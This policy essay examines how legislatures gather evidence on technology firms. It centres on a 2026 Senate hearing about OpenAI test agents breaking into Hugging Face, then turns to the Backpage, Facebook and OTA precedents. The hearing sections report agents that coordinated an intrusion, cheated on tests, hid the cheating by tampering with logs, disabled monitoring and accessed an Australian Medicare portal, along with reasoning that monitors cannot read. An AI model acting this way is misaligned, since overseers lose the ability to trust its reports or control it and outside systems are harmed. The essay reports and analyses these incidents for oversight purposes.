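Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private, hour-long briefing on September 16 for senators of both parties, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. As with Schumer's forums, outsiders have no public record from which to judge what senators learned.

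### The hearing of September 30

Hawley held his hearing the day before OpenAI's answers were due, so his colleagues could not count on having them when they questioned witnesses. He said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before, five days ahead of the hearing. OpenAI was still willing to talk to legislators in meetings that left no transcript. The company said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), and Altman had met Senator Raphael Warnock on Capitol Hill in late July.

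Five people testified under oath, and the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists them with their statements. None worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face or a federal agency. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the most specific evidence. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during the test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined the shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

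In August, House members wrote to Johnson about "a model" that escaped, but by Painter's count about 7 percent of the agents took part in the break-in, and they coordinated with one another. He also testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering with logs. Breaking into Hugging Face was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal", he said. If so, a committee that asked only how OpenAI secures its test environments would miss the more worrying question of why so many agents tried to deceive their testers.

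Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and they could not fully understand it.

Hobbhahn's answer bears on OpenAI's promise after the break-in to monitor its advanced models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. This monitoring works only if people, or software they trust, can read the reasoning. Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable solution for unreadable reasoning, and that training other models to translate it would be "very brittle". He recommended that developers keep models' reasoning open to human inspection, and that independent evaluators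 examine models throughout their development. A short, specific question had given senators a fact they could compare with a company's promise, as Shoebridge's had in Australia.

Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, told senators how someone had used an AI system to attack the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system pointed the attacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the utility had changed its default passwords. A person attacking with AI is a different problem from agents acting against their developer's wishes, and a law that addressed one might do little about the other. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, warned that companies might soon put AI systems in charge of building their successors.

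Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said victims could already sue for negligence or over a defective product, and regulators could act against deceptive business practices. But hacking laws usually require proof that someone intended the crime, so they fit badly when no person did. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, which Hawley put more simply as "if you break it, you pay for it." Under strict liability, a developer pays for certain kinds of damage even if no one proves it was careless.

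The senators spent much of their time on China. Republicans on the subcommittee mostly argued that the United States must not fall behind. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst. Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. The hearing could hardly settle the disagreement, because none of the witnesses was there as an expert on Chinese AI policy.

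### Where the facts came from

| Fact | Who made it public | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped a test and entered Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | The two companies' investigations |
| Staff saw warning signs in late May, and tests resumed in July | OpenAI, August | OpenAI's internal investigation |
| Monitoring systems had been off during earlier tests | Reuters | Journalists' reporting |
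| The agents used at least ten other undisclosed sites | Six research groups, September | Research from outside the company |
| About 700 of 10,000 agents took part in the break-in | METR's president, September | METR's study of the incident |
| An AI model's reasoning was already partly unreadable | Apollo Research's chief executive, September | Earlier research on an OpenAI model |
| An agent entered an Australian health statistics portal | The Australian government, September | OpenAI's disclosure to the government |
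| Altman declined to testify | Hawley, September | Hawley's invitation |

Only the last fact came from the subcommittee itself. It had evaluators give their findings in public and under oath to senators who could ask what the findings meant. That was useful because few senators are likely to have read 91 pages of technical analysis, and Gallego's exchange shows that questioning can bring out the implications of a finding. Udall's subcommittee also relied on other people's criticisms, but it got a formal answer from the NRC. The Senate subcommittee has not yet got one from OpenAI.

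The hearing also did not establish why tests resumed in July, a decision Hawley had called reckless. Only someone from OpenAI could have explained it, and Hawley did not compel anyone to attend. Two weeks later, British MPs questioned an OpenAI representative about evidence from the company's former employees.

### After the hearing

By early December, neither Hawley nor OpenAI appeared to have published the answers to the 16 questions, and the documents he requested had not become public. There was also no public sign that the subcommittee had issued a subpoena, held a second hearing or written a report. OpenAI may have answered privately, but outsiders cannot check that, and other committees could not easily build on private answers.

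The incident led to several bills, but most of them did not result from the hearing. In July, Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it judged too dangerous. The day before the witnesses spoke, Hawley announced his plan to make companies liable for reckless design. A third bill would have federal standards-setters write guidance on securing agents and keeping tamper-proof logs of what they do, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Its standards would be voluntary for most organisations. None of these had become law by early December.

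The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, the day before the hearing, President Trump and Speaker Johnson met AI executives behind closed doors, although Casar and his colleagues had asked for open hearings. The executives signed a document calling for "layers of controls and audits", which Trump described as "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, argued that voluntary commitments would not be enough to prevent "empty declarations". He also worried that nobody knew how many incidents had occurred, because companies might never report some of them.

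### California's subpoena

While senators waited for voluntary answers, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Reports also suggested that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

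On November 16, less than seven weeks after the subpoena, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He also calls its conduct a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

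OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's disclosures support the first point, but it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI deceived the public, because that claim depends on what OpenAI itself promised.

The public does not yet know what the subpoena produced. Some of the evidence Bonta cites came from OpenAI, such as its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He could have quoted that disclosure without a subpoena. The subpoena's value will become clearer if the state introduces documents at trial that OpenAI had not published. A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in late September, seeking an order barring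 the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called that suit meritless.

### Australia finds out three months later

Kim's worry about unreported incidents proved well founded in Australia. In June 2026, during a test run that involved research into public spending on medicines, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Australian government announced the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

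OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that nothing indicated it had seen patients' personal details (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*). The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Both accounts can be true, since a file of aggregate figures can be non-public. The government began its own investigation, which was still working out how far the agent had gone. Three other government systems might also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

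Albanese complained directly to Altman and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Officials may share some of the blame for the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and text messages that revealed delays and worries in Canberra. Such records let people check a government's account as well as a company's.

Parliament did not uncover the breach. The committee that recommended a safety regulator in November reported only two months after the breach became public, so it had little time to investigate. Australian legislators can now judge any future reporting rule by whether the government would have been informed in June under that rule.

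### The four questions

It is too early to judge durable oversight, so the last column shows only what was under way in early December 2026.

| Case | What was new to lawmakers? | How did they get it? | What did they use it for? | What was under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' letters | Nothing that anyone can trace to the letters | Requests that companies could ignore | To argue for hearings | No hearing that came from them |
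| Hawley's investigation and hearing | Evaluators' figures, and doubts about monitoring models' reasoning | Testimony from outside experts; OpenAI's answers are not public | To support bills already planned | No published report or further hearing |
| California's investigation | Not yet public | A subpoena, and OpenAI's own publications | A lawsuit by the attorney general | The lawsuit |
| Australia's response | A breach of a government system | Disclosure by OpenAI, months late | To press OpenAI, and to raise the issue at the UN | Last known: a government investigation |

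### Proposals for a fuller investigation

Several people had proposed a more thorough inquiry before Hawley's hearing. On July 30, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen urged Congress to hold hearings at once and obtain every relevant incident report and technical finding. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, particularly wanted to know what happened between when Hugging Face repelled the intrusion and when OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI's August account gave dates for that period, but the underlying records are not public.

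The day before the hearing, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which argues that the government must evaluate systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation. Such an inquiry would have to look beyond Hugging Face. Examining Anthropic's tests and the Medicare breach as well would show whether the same weaknesses recur across companies, which a separate letter to each company cannot do. The select committee that Lieu (2025) proposed would be well suited to this work, since no existing committee covers the whole subject.

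A fuller inquiry might resemble the Kemeny commission, which used sworn depositions and internal papers. Such an inquiry would question the OpenAI employees who saw the message board in May and those who approved the July tests. It would read the unredacted report and give independent analysts far longer than six days with the agents' messages. It could also compare OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's records, as the investigators in the battery example compared a company's log with the fire service's.

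OpenAI mainly objects that it has already done much of this. Its August account was unusually candid, and it invited scrutiny from critics by giving METR and Redwood access. But the company still decided how much time the reviewers had and what to redact. The Lewis group, which reviewed the NRC's reactor study, included some of that study's critics and had far more time.

Another objection is that other companies may write less down about the next incident. OpenAI had no duty to publish so much, and its disclosures became material for a Senate investigation and a state lawsuit. Meta's former researchers described a similar reaction after Haugen's disclosures. This is a serious drawback of relying on volunteered information, and punishing candour would make it worse. Branch's call for mandatory incident reporting is probably the best answer, because a company that must report gains less by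 staying quiet. Until such a rule exists, investigators might reasonably be more lenient with companies that disclose early.

A full public account of how the agents got in could also help other attackers. That risk justifies closed depositions and some redactions, but not letting the company alone decide what a committee may see.

Opponents of regulation have a broader complaint. Trump said in August that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", and the Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee feared losing ground to China. These are arguments about what Congress should do with its findings. Answering questions about past tests would take lawyers' and engineers' time but not stop a company from training its next model.

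Finally, Congress could leave the matter to the courts. Bonta and the private plaintiffs already have lawyers and can seek OpenAI's records, so a parallel inquiry would duplicate some of their work. It might also make witnesses more cautious, since anything they told senators could be used at trial. But a court decides whether a company broke existing law, and the parties can settle before the evidence comes out. Neither a ruling nor a settlement would show Congress whether the law is adequate.

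Congress may soon have a better chance to find out. When Democrats take control in January 2027, the House Democrats who wrote letters in August will no longer need a Republican speaker to schedule the hearings they asked for. But Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his questions could lapse unless his successor takes them up.

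## When have subpoenas and document orders revealed what requests did not?

Hawley's letter of September 2026 did not oblige OpenAI to answer, and his invitation did not oblige Altman to appear. Neither a committee chair's letter nor a minority member's has legal force. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, points out that such requests become binding only when someone with the authority issues a subpoena. Even then, a company may refuse, so it matters a great deal who is willing to enforce the subpoena.

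### Who can issue a subpoena in Congress

All standing committees and subcommittees can subpoena witnesses and documents. Traditionally, a member proposes a subpoena, and the committee debates it and votes. If the motion passes, the chair has to sign the subpoena, even if they voted against it. In the 1990s the House let Dan Burton, the Republican chair of its oversight committee, issue subpoenas without a vote, and most House committees have since given their chairs the same power.

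Senate chairs usually need the agreement of the senior minority member or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only exceptions are the chairs of the Homeland Security Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who need only notify the minority. Hawley's subcommittee belongs to the Homeland Security Committee, so that committee's Republican chair could have subpoenaed OpenAI without Democratic consent.

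In the House, minority members can propose a subpoena for a witness during a hearing. Most such motions fail, but in 2025 Representative Summer Lee, a Democrat, persuaded enough Republicans on an oversight subcommittee to vote to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although the chair opposed it. The Senate has no equivalent rule. Minority members of either chamber can also publish their own report or ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to investigate.

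A subpoena can also require someone to give a deposition. In the 2025–26 Congress, every standing House committee except Rules can take depositions. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that each side questions the witness for up to 60 minutes per round. Unlike a member's turn at a public hearing, that is long enough to take a witness through a chain of emails.

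Lying to a committee is a federal crime even without an oath, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law covers interviews with staff as well as hearings, and hiding documents to obstruct an inquiry is a separate offence. Both offences apply to people who cooperate voluntarily, so a company that lies in reply to an informal letter can still be prosecuted, though only by the Justice Department.

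### What a company may refuse

A subpoena must serve lawmaking and also fall within the committee's remit. In 1953 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to tell a committee who bought his organisation's political books. The committee was investigating lobbying, and the justices held that its remit covered direct approaches to Congress, not attempts to influence public opinion.

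Under the Fifth Amendment, individual witnesses may refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them, but corporations may not. The Supreme Court has never struck down a congressional subpoena on First Amendment grounds, though concerns about free speech can still influence members. In 1971 the House declined to hold the president of CBS in contempt for withholding unbroadcast film from a documentary about the Pentagon. Committees also claim the right to decide whether to respect the confidentiality of a company's communications with its lawyers, although a Supreme Court comment in 2020 cast some doubt on this.

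A company cannot legally withhold documents from Congress because they contain trade secrets. Federal courts have held that a law against releasing information to the public does not stop anyone from giving it to Congress. In practice, committees bargain, and may accept redactions or issue a "friendly subpoena" to a company that wants to cooperate but has promised someone confidentiality. A committee that receives confidential material in closed session can release it only by majority vote.

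Classification is probably not a legal excuse for withholding documents either. Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, although their staff do, and a committee can agree to read documents in a secure government building. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so most of an AI developer's records would not qualify, but the results of tests it ran for a defence agency might.

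### How Congress enforces a subpoena

Under an 1857 law, either chamber of Congress can refer a person who defies a subpoena to federal prosecutors. The offence carries up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department claims the right to decide whether to bring a case, so a company on good terms with the administration may face little risk of prosecution. A conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the documents.

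A civil lawsuit is better suited to getting withheld documents, because a judge can order the subpoena's recipient to comply, and anyone who still refuses is in contempt of court. A 1978 law lets the Senate bring such cases against private parties in the federal court in Washington. The House has no such law, but judges have allowed several of its suits.

The third method is arrest. Either chamber can send its Sergeant at Arms to detain a witness until the witness cooperates, though neither has done so since the 1930s. Senator Sam Ervin's threat to use this power during the Watergate investigation helped him get testimony from President Nixon's aides.

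A company usually cannot ask a court to cancel a subpoena in advance. It has to refuse, wait for Congress to act, and then argue its case. Few disputes get that far. Rapallo counts 23 contempt votes in the full House or Senate between 1980 and 2022.

### Backpage

Backpage, a classified-advertising website with estimated revenue of more than $150 million a year, dominated the market for commercial sex advertisements. In April 2015 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Claire McCaskill, began to investigate online sex trafficking. Backpage maintained that it screened advertisements to keep traffickers out, and the senators wanted to see how the screening worked.

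The subcommittee issued a subpoena that summer and replaced it with a narrower one on October 1. Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, refused to comply fully, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protected a publisher's editorial decisions. In November he also failed to appear at a hearing despite a subpoena. On March 17, 2016, the Senate voted 96–0 to take him to court, its first such lawsuit in more than twenty years.

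By then the dispute concerned three of the subpoena's requests, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*. In August 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer ordered Ferrer to hand over the documents. She found that he had not searched for all of them or listed those he was withholding as legally confidential. Three courts refused Ferrer's requests for a delay, according to Inside Political Law (2016), a law firm's blog. The Supreme Court did so on September 13, almost a year after the narrower subpoena. Three days later Collyer ruled that he had waited too long to claim that some documents were confidential between the company and its lawyers.

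The subcommittee obtained more than a million pages. The staff report of January 2017 described software that removed words such as "lolita", "teenage" and "little girl" from advertisements before publishing them. By the company's estimate, it was editing 70 to 80 percent of its adult advertisements by late 2010. Investigators also found that Ferrer was the real buyer in an apparent sale to a Dutch company.

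Charities, police and journalists already knew that traffickers used Backpage. The new finding was that the company had altered advertisements in ways that hid evidence of crime. This mattered legally because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users write, but not for what the websites create themselves. In March 2016 an appeals court had relied on that law to reject a lawsuit by trafficking victims, and suggested that any remedy should come from legislators.

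Backpage closed its adult section in the United States within hours of the report. The next day Ferrer and other senior figures invoked the Fifth Amendment and refused to answer questions, according to McCaskill's office in *They did not turn away ads selling children*. Their silence mattered little because senators could read out the executives' emails.

Portman, McCaskill and Senator Tom Carper then asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges, and McCaskill offered the evidence to local prosecutors in Missouri. In April 2018 federal authorities seized the site, Ferrer pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and President Trump signed the law that made it easier for victims to sue websites. Portman had sponsored the Senate's version of that law and used the report to argue for it. The subcommittee was only partly responsible for these outcomes, because California had already charged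 Ferrer in October 2016 and prosecutors seized Backpage under existing law.

The case was less useful as a precedent. In May 2017 an appeals court ruled that the dispute was over because the subcommittee had finished its work, and set aside Collyer's rulings. It also held that courts could not order Congress to return the documents. Just Security's *Judicial Enforcement of a Senate Subpoena of Backpage.com* called the subcommittee's argument very strong on the facts but noted the tension between oversight and civil liberties. A committee that can demand one website's editorial records could also demand a newspaper's. Digital rights groups had supported Ferrer's appeal.

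The new law did not give Congress an ongoing source of information, and it may have made enforcement harder. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once, and that many sites had moved abroad, where investigators found it harder to get evidence.

### Britain's power to send for papers

Most House of Commons select committees can "send for persons, papers and records". They nearly always begin with an invitation and issue a formal order only if that fails. An order has no force outside the United Kingdom. If someone in the UK disobeys, the committee can ask the House to find them in contempt, but the House last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880.

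In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to appear before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee for its "fake news" inquiry, even after the committee ordered him to. The House found him in contempt and formally admonished him in April 2019. Three months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. In 2022 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making such refusals a crime, but Parliament has not done so.

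British committees protect trade secrets by hearing witnesses in private and removing sensitive passages before publishing evidence. Ministers largely control what secret government material a select committee sees. A separate body of MPs and peers, the Intelligence and Security Committee, examines the intelligence agencies in private.

### The Commons "fake news" inquiry

Damian Collins chaired the inquiry, which began in 2017 and grew to cover Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's use of personal data. In March 2018 he invited Mark Zuckerberg to testify. Facebook instead sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, and the committee complained that he had failed to answer about 40 questions properly. Collins threatened to summon Zuckerberg the next time he visited Britain. Zuckerberg still didn't come, and that November members of nine countries' parliaments questioned another Facebook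 executive, who sat beside an empty chair left for Zuckerberg.

Collins had meanwhile found another source of evidence. Six4Three, a small American company whose app found photographs of people in swimwear, was suing Facebook in California for cutting off its access to data about users' friends. It had obtained internal Facebook emails through the lawsuit, and the court had sealed them. In November 2018 its founder, Ted Kramer, visited London on business. The committee ordered him to hand over the documents, and when he hesitated, the House's Serjeant at Arms, its security officer, had him escorted to Parliament. He gave up the files after officials warned him that he could face a fine or imprisonment.

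The threat of imprisonment was hard to take seriously because the House of Commons had not imprisoned anyone for 138 years, but Kramer was a foreign visitor with little time to get advice. A large company's lawyers would probably have refused to comply. The California judge was furious that Parliament had documents he had sealed, and Kramer had to explain his actions.

On December 5 the committee published about 250 pages. They showed that Facebook had let selected companies, including Netflix, Airbnb and Lyft, keep fuller access to data after it restricted other developers. Staff had discussed linking access to how much a company spent on advertising. In January 2013 an executive proposed blocking Vine, Twitter's new video app, from finding users' Facebook friends. Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." In other emails, employees worried about the public reaction to collecting Android users'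 call records.

Facebook said that Six4Three had chosen the documents to support a baseless lawsuit, that it had never sold people's data, and that users had agreed to share their call records. The first objection was fair, because the committee had only one side's selection of Facebook's files. But the emails showed executives discussing what Facebook should get in return for special access, and its written answers to Congress had not revealed those discussions.

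The committee's final report, in February 2019, accused Facebook of knowingly breaking data protection and competition law and called for an independent regulator. The government published its plan for a regulator in April, but it had promised new legislation in May 2018, six months before Kramer's visit. The data protection regulator had also announced its £500,000 fine against Facebook before the committee had the emails. In July 2019 the competition regulator began a study of digital advertising, which both the committee and an expert review for the government had recommended.

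In the United States, the FTC used the Vine email episode in its 2020 case against Facebook, but a judge ruled the following year that the conduct was too old to support that part of the case. In Britain, the committee set up a subcommittee on disinformation, which ended when Parliament dissolved in November 2019.

### Five chief executives in January 2024

The Senate Judiciary Committee, which Durbin chaired, used subpoenas mainly to compel testimony. It wanted the heads of five companies to appear on January 31, 2024, to answer questions about the sexual exploitation of children online. Zuckerberg and TikTok's Shou Chew agreed to testify, but the committee subpoenaed Linda Yaccarino of X, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Jason Citron of Discord. X and Discord refused to accept the subpoenas on their executives' behalf, so the committee asked the US Marshals to deliver them.

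In the best-known exchange, Senator Josh Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologise to families in the audience. Zuckerberg stood and told them he was sorry for what they had been through. Senator Tom Cotton repeatedly asked Chew, who is Singaporean, about his citizenship and whether he had ever belonged to the Chinese Communist Party. Neither exchange taught senators much about how the companies protected children.

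Some questions got useful answers. The executives said how many people worked on safety, from about 40,000 each at Meta and TikTok to about 2,300 at X. These figures were hard to compare because each company decided whom to count. Senator Lindsey Graham asked Citron about a series of bills, and Citron would not endorse any of them outright. Yaccarino supported a bill that would let victims sue platforms, a commitment lawmakers could hold her to.

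The most specific evidence came from emails that senators released that day, which showed that in 2021 Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, had asked Zuckerberg for more staff to work on users' well-being, and that the company had not provided them. The emails let Blumenthal ask Zuckerberg about a particular decision. The REPORT Act, which became law that May, requires platforms to report child sex trafficking and keep the evidence for longer. However, the Senate had already passed it in December 2023, and the hearing's main contribution was probably publicity.

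| Case | What was new to lawmakers? | How did they get it? | What did they use it for? | What was still running years later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpage, 2015–17 | The company had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime | A subpoena that a court enforced | A criminal referral and the 2018 law | The right to sue, but no regular reports |
| Commons "fake news" inquiry, 2017–19 | Facebook's reasons for giving or refusing access to data | An order to a visitor who held another company's emails | To support regulation that ministers had already promised | Nothing directly; Ofcom's later powers had several origins |
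| Five chief executives, 2024 | Safety staffing figures and a few positions on bills | Compelled attendance, with leaked or released emails | To campaign for bills, most of which stalled | Nothing that clearly came from it |

### Why an unused subpoena still matters

A company that refuses a request from a chair with subpoena power risks a broader demand and a contempt vote that would make the news. Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016) argues that most companies cannot bear that publicity. Backpage, whose reputation was already poor, could bear it more easily. Most companies therefore negotiate, and congressional subpoenas are relatively rare. During a two-year investigation of drug prices, a House committee obtained 1.5 million pages of private documents without issuing a subpoena.

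When a company hands over documents voluntarily, outsiders cannot tell what it left out. A subpoena at least creates a legal duty to search for everything it covers, and lets a committee demand a list of what the company is withholding. Minority members have much less leverage unless their party is likely to win the next election, when a company may not want to annoy a future chair.

Using the power also has drawbacks. Backpage delayed handing over its documents by a year, which would be a long time in AI. A House committee has to finish within two years because its subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress. Compelled witnesses arrive with lawyers and may say as little as possible, as Ferrer did.

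Partisan use is probably the greatest threat to the value of the subpoena power. Burton issued more than 1,000 subpoenas on his own authority, overwhelmingly about Democratic Party and government officials. *A Roadmap for Congressional Oversight and Investigations*, a plan by Lasher, a New York Democrat, counts at least 91 subpoenas from the House Judiciary Committee under the Republican Jim Jordan, including some to Meta and Google. It praises this tactic and recommends that Democrats use investigations to "shape the narrative of the 2028 elections". Companies that expect partisan treatment have a better excuse to resist, and members of the other party have less reason to vote for enforcement. Portman and McCaskill won all 96 votes partly because they had worked together from the start.

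### What to demand from a frontier developer

A committee that asked for "all documents about safety" would invite a long dispute or get millions of irrelevant pages. The Supreme Court allows a subpoena to describe records by subject when investigators cannot know what exists, but the Backpage subpoena became easier to defend after the subcommittee narrowed it. For OpenAI's break-in and frontier developers in general, a committee could ask for the following.

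| Question | Records to name | What to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew about the agents' message board, and who approved the July tests? | Security alerts, staff messages and approvals from May to July 2026 | Depositions from the people who wrote them |
| What did the agents do? | Logs of their actions, their messages, and records of when monitoring was off | Hugging Face's logs |
| What did OpenAI leave out of its public account? | The unredacted version and earlier drafts | The findings of METR and Redwood Research |
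| Did a model pass its safety tests? | All results for that model, including failed and abandoned runs, with dates | The company's published safety report |
| Which unreleased models do staff use? | A dated list, with the systems each model can reach | Records of computer use |
| Could an employee steal a model? | Lists of who has access to the model files, and breach reports | Testimony from former employees |

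None of these requires the model itself or the details of how the company trained it, which are the secrets competitors and foreign governments would most like to steal. Staff could read the most sensitive logs on the company's premises. Unlike the Kemeny commission and the House antitrust staff, they would have to go through tens of thousands of messages written by software.

The British Parliament could obtain some of the same evidence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a Commons committee could order its managers to attend and bring documents, but it could not do the same to Altman, who is in San Francisco.

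The hardest part of writing a subpoena is knowing which records exist. Collins knew about the Six4Three emails because of a lawsuit, and senators knew about Instagram's studies because of Haugen. Without such a source, a committee could depose the employees who run a developer's testing and security systems before writing the subpoena, and ask what those systems record, who receives the alerts and how long the company keeps the logs.

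## How much difference do technical staff make?

A committee needs people who know which of a developer's logs to request and how to read them. Few members of Congress or their staff trained as scientists or engineers. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own agency for technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its closure allowed researchers to compare committees that had relied on the OTA with committees that had not.

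### How the OTA worked

In the 1960s, the congressional committees that oversaw federal research spending got most of their expert advice from the agencies that would spend the money. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the same weakness when it borrowed experts from the agency it supervised. Representatives Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, and Charles Mosher, a Republican, spent years arguing that Congress should have its own source of advice. Mosher called Congress "outmanned and outgunned", according to *I Want My OTA* (2026), an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment.

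The Office of Technology Assessment worked for congressional committees, so an individual member could not order a study. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, decided which requests to accept. For each study, staff recruited people with the right expertise, held workshops, and set up an advisory panel that included experts and interested parties with differing views. Outside reviewers then checked the draft, and the board voted on whether to release it. The finished report laid out options and their likely effects but did not recommend one, so members on opposite sides of a bill could use it.

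Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced some 750 reports in 23 years, or about 33 a year, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. It had around 140 staff and cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money.

The Office of Technology Assessment took most of a decade to win the trust of members of Congress. By 1977 its first director, Emilio Daddario, had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members also had their own aides working in the office. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party disputes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand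 is the Hard Part* (2026).

### From a request to a law on lie detectors

The OTA's study of lie detectors shows how a report could influence legislation. In March 1983 President Reagan issued a directive that let agencies require employees with access to secrets to take polygraph tests during investigations of leaks. Representative Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, asked the OTA whether the tests worked. The OTA published its answer that November.

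The OTA's analysts reviewed existing research on polygraph tests rather than running their own experiments. They discarded studies that fell below a minimum standard and compared the rest. In the ten remaining field studies, examiners correctly cleared innocent people from about 12 to 94 percent of the time. The analysts found some evidence that the tests did better than chance in investigations of a specific crime, but very little to support using them to screen whole workforces.

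Screening is harder because few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose that five of 1,000 employees are leaking secrets and that the test is right 95 percent of the time. It will catch about five leakers and flag about 50 loyal employees, so roughly ten out of eleven people who fail will be innocent.

The administration suspended the polygraph part of the directive in 1984. Four years later Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants and staff. But it exempted the government, whose employees Brooks had asked about. Supporters of the Act cited the OTA's review, but trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for a ban, and many states already restricted the tests.

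The study counts as usable knowledge because members used its finding, which anyone could check against the published research. It did not create durable oversight, because the Act, though still in force, does not require anyone to keep studying polygraphs.

### The case for closing it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, and their House leaders had promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. In June 1995 the House still voted to keep the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) going with money taken from the Library of Congress, but the Senate would not fund it, and the office closed that September.

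Representative Frank Lucas, who was a member at the time, explained the critics' reasons at a December 2019 hearing on whether to revive the office. Many Republicans had thought it duplicated other sources of advice and had strayed from its non-partisan purpose, according to the printed record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020). Critics also thought it was slow, because a full assessment often took 18 months or more and a bill might pass or die before the report arrived.

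Slowness was a weakness, though not in every case. The polygraph review appeared only eight months after Reagan's directive, partly because it drew on existing studies.

The charge that the OTA duplicated other bodies' work is easier to check, because those bodies should have been able to take over when it closed. Peter Blair, a former OTA official, was working by 2019 for the National Academies, which advise the government on science. He told the hearing that congressional requests to the Academies doubled after the OTA closed, then fell back to their usual level the next year. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions quickly, never tried to replace the OTA's long studies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) did not start assessing technologies until 2002. Blair had a personal attachment to the OTA, but the dates and the pattern of requests support him.

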